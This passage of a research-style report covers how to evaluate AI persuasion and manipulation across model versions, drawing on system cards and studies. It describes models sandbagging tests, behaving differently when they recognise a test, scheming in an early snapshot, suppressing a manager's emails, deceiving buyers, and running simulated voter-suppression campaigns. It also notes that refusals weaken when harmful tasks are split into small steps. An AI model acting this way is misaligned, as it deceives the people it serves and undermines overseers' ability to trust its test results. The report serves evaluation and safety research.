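It would be sensible to write down a stopping rule beforehand. For example, work could end when the last doubling of effort adds less than half a point and the transcripts show no failure the team could easily fix. The budget should match the attacker's. Developers can repeat the work on closed models when better methods appear, but they can't recall open weights, so evaluations of open-weight models need a margin for the methods others will develop over the following years.

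### Recording what surrounds the released version

The same weights can give very different results under different instructions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model answered harmful requests through the API and on the web. When the system prompt included a refusal policy, the model reasoned about the policy and refused far more of these requests.

An evaluator who tests the released version should record the exact system prompt, or state that there was none, along with the reasoning settings and the filters that were on. For instance, Anthropic ran its agent tests of Claude Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the deployed system might refuse more often than the refusal rates from those tests suggest.

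Evaluators need to record when a fallback model answers in place of the one they are testing. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some queries to the older Claude Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes how this complicated testing for outside evaluators. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch appeared only in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to find out which model had answered. Through the API, queries that triggered the safeguards were refused, and evaluators could either count the refusal as a failure or retry the query with Opus 4.8.

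Evaluators could then report a "pure" result for Fable 5 alone or a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. For a persuasion test, they should report both and record which model wrote each reply. The pure result leaves out the requests that triggered the filters, which may include the most dangerous ones, so it isn't neutral.

Falling back to an older model can make a system more willing to do harm but less capable of it. When Anthropic ran a behavioural audit of Fable 5.1 with its filters and fallbacks on, the older models that took over were somewhat less aligned but could also give less help to someone with bad intentions. The fallbacks in that test covered cybersecurity, biology and AI research, so an ordinary political conversation would seldom trigger one, though an agent that creates accounts and works around bans might.

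#### Refusal and inability

Refusal rates depend on training choices and can rise or fall from one release to the next. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade people of plainly harmful things. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in 35% of cases, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried in less than 10%. These rates measure how often each model was willing to try, so they don't show that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had lost the ability to persuade or that Gemini had gained it.

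Released models carry out many persuasion tasks without refusing. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 refused only 2.1% of the political prompts in Anthropic's even-handedness test, including some that asked it to convince the user of a position. An evaluator can therefore test ordinary political persuasion directly on the released version. The helpful-only version is needed for tasks that the released version refuses, such as voter suppression.

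### Testing while the model is still in training

Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training and found that different ones were strongest in different areas, so it took all their scores into account and often reported the highest. It did not compare the snapshots on persuasion, but their persuasiveness could vary in the same way.

Taking the highest score is cautious, but it makes the model look more persuasive than it is. Suppose six snapshots are equally persuasive and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. The highest of the six results will be about 1.27 points too high on average. That may be acceptable when the aim is to rule out a danger, but it is misleading in a comparison with a released version that the evaluator tested only once. Testing the highest-scoring snapshot again on new participants corrects this.

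Testing early is most useful for persuasion studies that involve people, because a study with thousands of participants can take weeks and the final weights may exist for only a short time before release. A developer could run the large study on a nearly final snapshot and a smaller one on the release candidate, with some of the same issues and prompts in both. Employees may also be using the early snapshot by then, in which case it needs testing too. The base model is available even earlier, so prediction tests on it can run while post-training continues.

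An early result may not hold for the final weights. In 2025 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic believed that the released version would have done much better, but Apollo did not test it. Further post-training can also make a model more dangerous, as the difference between the two GPT-4o releases suggests, so a reassuring result may not hold after it.

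Early in training, a high score should count for more than a low one, because a low score doesn't show that the model will still be safe after months of further training. A high score is a reason to start work on safeguards and plan a larger test. After any major change to post-training, the developer should repeat at least the small study.

### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

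A model can also distort the comparison by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* repeated an earlier test in which a model does simple arithmetic after reading that a high score would interfere with a goal in its system prompt. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the standard one. In its written reasoning, it put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy, whereas the standard version often recognised the setup as a test and rejected it. An evaluator who used the helpful-only version to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities could therefore have picked the version more likely to hide them. Most of the other helpful-only models in the study did not have this problem.

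Anthropic checked for sandbagging in 500 transcripts of the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests and 300 of the standard version on hacking tests. A grading model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader caught every case, zero in 500 means the true rate is probably below about 0.6%. But a grader can miss a model that underperforms slightly without visible signs, and the check did not cover the influence campaigns.

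Further training is another way to check whether a model is sandbagging, or holding back. A model that is holding back should improve sharply after training on a few good examples, while one that lacks the skill should improve slowly. Ordinary post-training often makes a model worse at predicting people than its base model, so this decline is not evidence of sandbagging.

#### How much awareness differs between versions

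Models increasingly recognise tests, and versions of the same model differ in how often they do. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026), awareness of being tested rose steadily during the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 4.5, and unpublished data on OLMo 3.1 32B show a sharp rise during post-training. A difference in results between a base model and a released version may therefore arise partly because only the released version recognises the test.

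*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post, reviews Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These numbers don't show whether the choices were better or worse than they would have been without that awareness, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of this.

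*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment which suggests that the effect can be large. It used one task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, but an evaluator who added such a line would find a much bigger improvement between the two models than one who left it out.

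Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning or a restriction. All six handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a wrong one. This may explain the experiment with Fable 5.2, because the added line partly stated what the benchmark measured.

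Anthropic studied Mythos 5.1's internal activity, mostly in an early snapshot, and found that in some cases the model represented its surroundings as fake and the task as a test of whether it would refuse, yet still complied. This may explain some bad behaviour in tests, so a high attempt count could overstate what a model would do to a real person.

Reading the model's written reasoning catches only some of the cases where it recognises a test. The Mythos 5.1 study also found cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. Researchers can study the effect of written awareness by editing the reasoning. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher reports that covert behaviour increased when the team removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when it inserted them. The effect was clear but partial, possibly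 because removing the written thoughts leaves unwritten awareness in place.

To count manipulation attempts, the evaluator should run every version on the same tasks with at least two prompts, one neutral and one that correctly states what the test measures. Suppose the released version tries to manipulate people in 12% of runs with the neutral prompt and 4% with the other, while the helpful-only version does so in 60% and 58%. The helpful-only version then looks 5 times as manipulative as the released one under the neutral prompt and 14.5 times as manipulative under the other. Because the ratios differ so much, the evaluator should publish both and look for evidence from real use before relying on either.

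## Choosing measures that can tell the versions apart

A model can score low on a persuasion test because it argues badly or because it declines to argue. Post-training changes both, so an evaluator who measures them together can't tell why one version scored lower than another.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model is asked to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to a factual question. A second model reads the paragraph and then answers the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Among the paragraphs that supported the claim, its success rate was 91%, against a median of 63%.

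Even the 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model in effect selected which third of the paragraphs to write as asked, and those may have been the easier ones.

### Matching the measure to the version

Ability is best measured in a version that doesn't refuse, and willingness to deceive or manipulate in the version that will talk to people or act for them.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues calculated scores both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out. The first method measures the model as users would encounter it, and the second measures how it performs when it complies. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word, so it scores zero by the first method and has no score by the second. Having no score is the right result if the question is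 about the model's ability, because its refusals don't show whether it could have succeeded.

A difference in general competence can also look like a difference in persuasion. In a test where models argued for opinions on social issues, the ranking of the fifteen models correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on standard tests of knowledge and following instructions. A poorly made helpful-only version could score low only because it is less competent.

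The test's own limits can also distort the comparison. One of the nine tests was a debate in which the researchers cut each message off at 512 tokens. Without the limit, the models ranked very differently (the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.21). Length limits most disadvantage models that reason in writing before they answer, so they could make a version with reasoning training look less persuasive than an earlier checkpoint.

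### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

The study by Akbulut and colleagues is the most thorough attempt so far to measure manipulative behaviour and its effect separately. It had 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Participants in the public policy studies discussed issues such as police use of live facial recognition. Those in the finance studies divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and those in the health studies chose between two invented food supplements.

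The model was Gemini 3 Pro, apparently with its safety training in place, since the researchers suggest that its built-in guardrails on health may have made it less engaging on that topic. The results therefore come from something close to a released version, tested under two different prompts. A helpful-only version might have done better, especially on health.

The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side from the model (or, in the control group, from the cards) had switched sides by the end.

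| Subject | Model told to use manipulative tactics | Model given only a covert goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Talking to the model was much more effective than reading cards in finance, somewhat more effective in public policy, and more effective in health only when the model was instructed to manipulate. The domains differed partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive, so the model had less room to outperform them.

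The effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative model staked bonus money on their investment choice, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In public policy, 15% gave part of their bonus to a campaign group, compared with 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluator who measures only attitudes may overstate how much any version changes behaviour.

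#### Manipulative behaviour and success

In the public policy conversations, a grading model checked the tested model's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one appeared in 8.8% of replies when the tested model had only the covert goal, and in 30.3% when it had instructions to manipulate. The rate of manipulation more than tripled, while the share of people who switched sides rose from 46% to 49%.

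That comparison is less precise than it looks because each group had just over 500 people who could switch. The true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points against manipulation to about 10 points in its favour. Instructions to manipulate clearly helped on some other measures, such as switching in health. The study does rule out a simple relationship in which more manipulation means more success.

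Individual tactics also differed in how they correlated with persuasion. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and in some cases the causation may be reversed, since a model may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting.

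This matters for comparing versions because safety training may well reduce the number of manipulative replies. A released version that manipulates a third as often as the helpful-only one could still change as many minds with ordinary arguments.

The grading model needs checking too. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set of borderline cases when compared with ordinary human raters. Two versions of a model can have quite different styles, and the grader may misjudge one more often than the other, so it would be sensible for people to check a sample of replies from each version.

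Finally, the participants have to be comparable. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested an early snapshot on Americans and the final version on Indians could not tell whether a difference in results came from the model or the participants.

### Counting attempts to persuade

Nobody can ethically measure how well a model recruits people for terrorism, so FAR.AI's test measures only whether the model tries. In the test, described in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), the tested model is told to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, and a third model judges from its messages whether it tried. The statements fall into six categories that range from harmless facts and opinions ("Cake is better than pie") through conspiracy theories to plainly harmful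 acts such as abducting people for ransom.

In the first results, from August 2025, most models tried to persuade on almost any topic outside the last category. On plainly harmful topics, Claude Opus 4 still tried in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o refused only 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the topic.

Six months later, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the same team found that newer models differed more from one another. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in almost every plainly harmful case, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried in very few. The low rates for GPT and Claude were mostly limited to that category. On conspiracy theories and undermining human control, they refused only 15% to 20% of the time.

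Settings had as much influence as the choice of model. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in about 90% of harmful cases at its low reasoning setting but in about 25% at its high one. Someone who ran only the high setting might have reported that it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 35%, rather than much worse. Removing two sentences from the prompt, including one that told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it", lowered the 90% rate to 75%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every reasoning level.

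These rates measure how willing the released versions were to comply, not how capable they were. In the original study, only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both small and old models, complied more often than Gemini 3 Pro. The rates also rose and fell steeply between successive releases of Gemini Pro within a year.

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a change in willingness. After Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it almost never refused, even on topics such as torture and mass murder. The attempt count jumped because the training had removed the refusals, so the jump isn't evidence that the model had become any better at persuading.

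An attempt count is therefore a good way to compare a released version with an earlier snapshot, or to check that a helpful-only version complies. It is a poor measure of danger, because it would make a clumsy model that always tries look more dangerous than a highly persuasive one that usually refuses.

### Why one task is not enough

In its test, FAR.AI instructs the model to persuade. Testing whether a model manipulates people on its own initiative requires situations where manipulation would be advantageous but the model could also behave honestly.

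Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, built six of these and ran 13,590 scenarios with six models. In the sales task, the model answers a buyer's five factual questions about a product that may have known defects, and a program compares its answers with the true specification. In the bargaining task, two models split 100 tokens according to how much each says it values them, so both can gain by exaggerating. In the inbox task, the model sorts a manager's email, and its system prompt hints that it should hide certain complaints.

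For each task, the researchers ranked the models by how often they manipulated when the instructions permitted it, then compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order was the same in two tasks, and 0 means there was no relationship. The average correlation across the first five tasks was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in a debate task manipulated least in sales.

With only six models, the average correlation across ten pairs of tasks would typically be about 0.14 away from zero even if the rankings were unrelated, so the result can't rule out a weak general tendency to manipulate. It does count strongly against a single trait that one test could capture.

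The larger comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues found a similar result. The eight tests that gave stable results had an average correlation of 0.25 with each other, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 0.50. The five tests of honest persuasion agreed fairly well (0.56), but the three tests of manipulation did not (0.03). Among the five most advanced models, the average agreement was zero. Part of the disagreement arose because different models refused different tasks, and leaving out refusals raised the average to 0.34.

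Suppose a helpful-only version misleads buyers in 30% of its answers and the released version does so in 5%. That is good evidence that safety training changed how the model sells things, but weak evidence about whether the released version would hide emails from its user, because the training may have covered sales talk but not tasks like managing an inbox. Both studies compared different models rather than versions of one model. Versions share their pretraining, so their ranking might be more consistent across tasks, but nobody appears to have checked. Until someone does, the evaluator should choose several tasks that fit the threat and report each result separately, since an average can hide a task where the ranking reverses.

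#### Pressure and permission

The conditions within a task also matter. Zaman and colleagues varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how useful manipulation was for reaching the goal. The instructions mattered most in the inbox and public-goods tasks, while the size of the penalty for exaggerating mattered most in bargaining. In the debate, sales and committee tasks, how much the model needed to distort the truth to succeed mattered most, so a sales test with only good products would have detected little manipulation by any model.

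A sentence in the prompt about performance targets barely changed the model's behaviour in the four tasks that used one, but a penalty built into the payoffs of the bargaining game changed it a lot. An evaluator who wants to put a version under pressure should therefore build that pressure into the task.

Some models reacted to instructions in unexpected ways. In the inbox task, GPT-5.5 hid slightly more of the complaints when the instructions only encouraged selfishness than when they openly allowed suppression. It may have recognised the open permission as a test. Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, suppressed about a fifth of the targeted messages even when told not to let the topic affect its decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 suppressed almost none under any instructions. A released version and a helpful-only version may differ under one set of instructions but not another, so the comparison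 needs at least three sets: one that forbids manipulation, one that doesn't mention it and one that allows it.

### Simulated listeners

Most of these tests, like Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns, use a language model as the target. A simulated listener costs very little, can be tested repeatedly without fatigue, and lets researchers try arguments that would be unethical to try on people. But Shapira and colleagues point out that nearly all research using models as stand-ins for people relies on post-trained models. On average, these predict people's behavior less well than base models do.

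Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared how eight post-trained models and real people responded to the same arguments. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. The researchers gave each model one reply at a time and had it play the poster and answer whether it was convinced.

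The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting one stranger's reaction to one comment is hard, and the study doesn't show how well a person would have done. Still, the models' judgments matched each other considerably more than they matched the posters', so the models seem to share a way of judging arguments that people don't. Replies that brought in new material did better with people and worse with the models.

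The choice of listener can also greatly change how persuasive a model appears. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.7 read the same replies, but Gemini was convinced by about 80% of them and GLM by about 33%.

This problem affects rankings less than absolute scores. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced their GPT listener with a Claude model in two tests, the rankings of persuaders stayed similar (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83). But both listeners were post-trained, so this could be another case of models agreeing with each other. The researchers also corrected a flaw in three of the original tests, where each model had tried to persuade a copy of itself, which makes a model that is hard to persuade look like a poor persuader. When versions are compared, they should all face the same listener.

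Simulated listeners may also affect how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with a model, the share of Gemini 3 Pro's replies that used manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when it was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it had only a covert goal. Some of the increase may come from the prompts, because the researchers could let the model act more aggressively when no real person was listening.

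#### Would a base model listen better?

A base model might make a more realistic listener, and so might a model trained on what people say rather than what a helpful assistant says. This is an inference, and the evidence so far covers only part of it.

Kang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models playing the customer in a travel-planning task revealed between 2.8 and 6.6 of their preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for real people and about 0.9 for base models. This difference could matter a lot for persuasion, because a listener who volunteers all its preferences makes the persuader's work much easier. Persuaders that never ask questions would do well against such a listener but might do worse against people who keep their reasons to themselves.

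Training on human text helps as well. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model directly on people's replies made the model's replies harder to tell from human ones in all four tests, while prompting and preference training had smaller or less consistent effects. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), models trained to play the user generally did better when they started from a base model than from an instruction-tuned one. They were better at revealing what the user wanted bit by bit and at ending a conversation, but no better at staying in their role.

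These studies measured whether a simulated person talks like a real one, but none tested whether it changes its mind when a real person would. In the survey results from Hu and colleagues, base models had an advantage only on questions that divided people. So a base model might be the better choice of listener for an argument about immigration, but the worse one for an appeal that nearly everyone reacts to in the same way.

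Researchers could easily find out more from the ChangeMyView data. One of the eight models was the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose base version is public. Researchers could give both versions the same pairs of replies, record the probability each assigns to a change of mind, and compare how often each gives the higher probability to the reply that changed the poster's mind. The forum data date from 2016 or earlier, so some of the outcomes may have been in the pretraining data, and the researchers would need newer posts to be sure.

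### How many people a comparison needs

A study with human participants avoids unrealistic listeners, but it can easily be too small to tell two versions apart. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated more often than earlier models, but said it had found no evidence that the model was more successful. FAR.AI objected in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, and that the error bars were too wide for the difference to be significant. FAR.AI thinks the newer model probably was more persuasive, but the data are also consistent with no difference, so the study does not show whether persuasiveness increased.

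An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the number of participants beforehand. To compare the average final attitude in two groups, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

people. This is the same formula as for the proposed experiment with predictors, where 16 stood for 2(1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points. σ is the standard deviation of people's attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100.

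Suppose σ is 25 points. For δ, we can use the gains that Hackenburg and colleagues found when a reward model chose the replies, which were 2.32 points for open models and 0.80 for commercial ones in their third experiment. Detecting a difference of 2.32 points requires 2 × 2.8² × 25² / 2.32², or about 1,820 people per group, and detecting 0.80 requires about 15,300. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Refusals therefore make a study more expensive, since if both versions refuse in half their conversations, the average difference between them also halves.

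Asking people to rate their attitude before the conversation reduces these numbers a lot. Most of the variation in final attitudes exists before anyone talks to a model, because people already disagree about the policy. Adjusting for the first rating removes the variation it predicts, so σ² shrinks to σ²(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the ratings before and after. If r is 0.8, the standard deviation falls from 25 to 15 points and the required sample falls to 36% of its original size.

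| Difference to detect | People per group, final attitude only | People per group, adjusted for first attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.32 points | 1,820 | 660 |
| 0.80 points | 15,300 | 5,500 |

The first rating could make participants change their answers less, since someone who has just rated a policy at 70 may want to stay consistent. That would affect the results for every version and could shrink the difference between them. The evaluator can check for this by skipping the first rating for a small random subset of participants.

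These numbers are for each group. A study of two versions also needs a control group if the evaluator wants to report how persuasive each version is, rather than only which is more persuasive.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) shows what a smaller study can and can't detect. It measured how much people's attitudes changed after they talked to versions of a model from successive training stages. Fine-tuning on persuasive data increased the change by d = 0.30, clearly more than chance. Subsequent preference training added nothing detectable (d = −0.01), but with roughly 160 people in each group, its true effect could be as high as about d = 0.2. If attitude change had a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of that size would be 3 points, more than the larger of the two differences in the table.

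Because results differ so much between tasks, an evaluator who wants an answer for each of three tasks needs a full sample of people for each. Few teams could afford that for every pair of versions. A team could instead run many tasks with several simulated listeners first, then recruit people for the tasks most relevant to the threat, including at least one where the versions looked the same, to check whether the simulated listeners had missed a difference.

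## What AI companies test now

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treat manipulation as a severe risk but test for it differently. Anthropic runs its main test on a helpful-only version of its model, with simulated people as its targets. Google DeepMind recruits real people, but the model in its published study seems to have kept its safety training. OpenAI rated its models for persuasion until April 2025. No developer appears to have reported a persuasion test on a base model.

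### Anthropic's two tiers

Anthropic sets its thresholds for manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has a separate Responsible Scaling Policy for catastrophic risks. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, AI research and alignment, but not manipulation.

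A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish and choose its targets systematically, with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships on its own, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

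Tier 2 therefore combines two kinds of skill, and a model might have one without the other. For example, a model could run 40 fake accounts, replace each account that gets banned and always post when its audience is online, but never change a reader's mind. It would meet the operational half of the definition but not the other half.

The percentages are hard to apply because "less than 10% human oversight" could refer to a share of the decisions, the steps or the working hours. Anthropic's account of its test doesn't convert scores into any of these, and it includes no separate conclusion about Tier 1.

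### The influence-campaign test

*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the test, traces it to the system card Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic changed the method in July, when it released Claude Opus 5, so earlier scores may not be comparable with later ones.

The model's task is to run a campaign lasting several weeks on a simulated network of several social media platforms. It has tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking how well its posts do. Account bans and limits on how fast it can post make this harder. In the voter suppression scenario, the model poses as ordinary citizens to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the domestic polarization scenario, it looks for divisions between demographic groups and inflames them with emotional messages written for each culture.

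Anthropic runs each of two scenarios eight times at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 48 runs per model. Harder levels have more fake personas, different platforms and longer campaigns. The published score for each scenario is the median of only the eight runs at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only version | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Domestic polarization, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
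| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic does not report how much scores varied between runs. If individual runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error would be about 1.3 points for a median of eight runs and about 1.9 points for the difference between two models. The gains of 5.5 and 5 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would then be too large to attribute to chance, but chance could easily explain the half-point difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in voter suppression. If the runs varied twice as much, both gains would be uncertain too.

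#### Where the threshold lies

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic's account of the test doesn't give the lowest score in that range. Its July assessment of the helpful-only Opus 5 gives a rough idea. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation, though it scored 26 out of 32 on polarization, only 2.5 points less than Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic applied one scale to both models, the Tier 2 range must begin between 26 and 28.5 for polarization, or between 23.5 and 29.5 for voter suppression.

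The last few points on the scale may be much harder to get than the rest, or Anthropic may also have relied on reading the transcripts. But a cut-off published in advance would let outsiders check the judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about Anthropic's biological tests for its next model, asking what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He calls such judgments a matter of "vibes", though he thinks they mostly lead to good decisions.

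#### Why Anthropic called the result inconclusive

Anthropic gives two reasons for not concluding that Mythos 5.1 had reached Tier 2. The first is saturation, meaning the model scored so close to the maximum that the test no longer clearly separates levels of ability near the threshold. If each run gets a whole-number score, a median of 29.5 means that at least four of the eight runs scored 30 or more.

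Saturation is a weaker reason to doubt the result than it seems. A test with a low ceiling can't measure how far a model has gone past a threshold, but a model above the threshold would also get a near-perfect score. Saturation casts doubt on the result only if a model below the threshold could score that high too. That could happen if the simulated platforms were easier to fool than real ones, which have years of data on fake accounts and staff who look for them.

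The second reason is much stronger. Part of the Tier 2 definition depends on things that only happen to people, such as coming to trust the model or still holding a changed belief after the conversation ends, but Claude simulates the targets in the test. Chen, Chen and Li found that models' judgments of what is convincing are closer to each other than to people's judgments, and here the campaigner and its audience come from the same model family. Anthropic doesn't say in its account which Claude model played the audience, so it is unclear whether each version faced the same one.

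Together, the scores are good evidence for the operational half of Tier 2 but almost no evidence about the interpersonal half. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 anyway, saying it was strengthening its mitigations and developing a more realistic test. That decision is easier to defend for a closed model whose released version refuses such campaigns than it would be for an open-weight model.

A better test of the interpersonal half would need human participants, but it wouldn't need a harmful goal. The helpful-only version could talk with volunteers over several weeks and encourage them to exercise or save more money. Researchers could measure how much the volunteers trusted it, then check a month later whether any changes in their views had lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues did this kind of follow-up after single conversations.

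#### How the tested variant relates to the final snapshot

Anthropic states that it ran all the tests of malicious use on the final snapshot of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. But it ran the influence campaign tests on a helpful-only variant. The two must have different weights, because the final snapshot refuses such requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how they are related.

If the variant split off early and missed some later training, the score of 29.5 would understate what an attacker with the final weights could do. The comparison with Mythos 5 assumes that Anthropic prepared both variants equally well. If the older variant still hesitated over some tasks and the newer one didn't, part of the 5.5-point gain came from better preparation rather than a more capable model.

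The same question applies to Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later. Anthropic reports that, among helpful-only variants, Opus 5.5 ran influence campaigns better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

### What Anthropic learns from the released version

The fully trained versions refused to take part in either scenario. Anthropic says they refused because both scenarios clearly violated its usage policy, so they may not refuse when the purpose is less obvious. Anthropic doesn't report how many times it tried or whether it rephrased the request.

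Anthropic also tested the trained model's refusals with 300 election-related prompts that broke the usage policy. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless reply 99.67% of the time. In longer conversations, where the user could keep pushing, it responded appropriately in only 90% of cases, give or take 5 points. On Anthropic's chat site, with the standard system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 100% on single requests and 88% in longer conversations. The system prompt therefore made no detectable difference in longer conversations, where the model was weakest.

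Mythos 5.1 often answered ambiguous requests by doing only the legitimate part. When a user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, it helped with the scene but left out the script of the call, because the script could be used just as well outside the novel to mislead voters. This reply is hard to score in a count of refusals, since the model did most of what the user wanted and withheld one part.

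The model refused harmful requests less often when it controlled a computer. It refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks, which covered surveillance, spreading harmful content and large-scale abuse of online services. An influence campaign could include any of these, so someone might get further by giving the model one small job at a time than by asking for the whole campaign.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When a system prompt told it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. A shop could exploit this by telling its chatbot to announce a fake sale deadline. Testing a helpful-only version would not reveal how often this happens, because that version lacks some of the training that would make it object.

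Opus 5.5 shows why both versions need testing. Compared with Opus 5, its helpful-only variant was better at running influence campaigns, while its safety-trained version handled long conversations about influence operations less well. Testing only one version would have missed either that the model had become more capable of harm or that its safety training had become less reliable in this area.

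### What the November 2026 system card can add

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Their system card again has a section on malicious influence campaigns, which Mowshowitz's review lists under the same number as before.

Mowshowitz considers the new model moderately more capable overall. On the September version of the campaign test, it could have scored at most 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5.1 on voter suppression and 3.5 points higher on polarization. A model twice as good as Mythos 5.1 at running campaigns might therefore score almost the same as one that was only slightly better. Distinguishing them would require harder scenarios or human targets.

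Anthropic's behavioural audit found more awareness of being tested in Mythos 5.2 than in Mythos 5.1, as cheema notes, and this could also affect the campaign test. A model that recognises that the social network is an imitation might refuse because it is being tested, or carry out the campaign because no real people would be harmed. The audit tested the trained model, and the helpful-only variant could differ.

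### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

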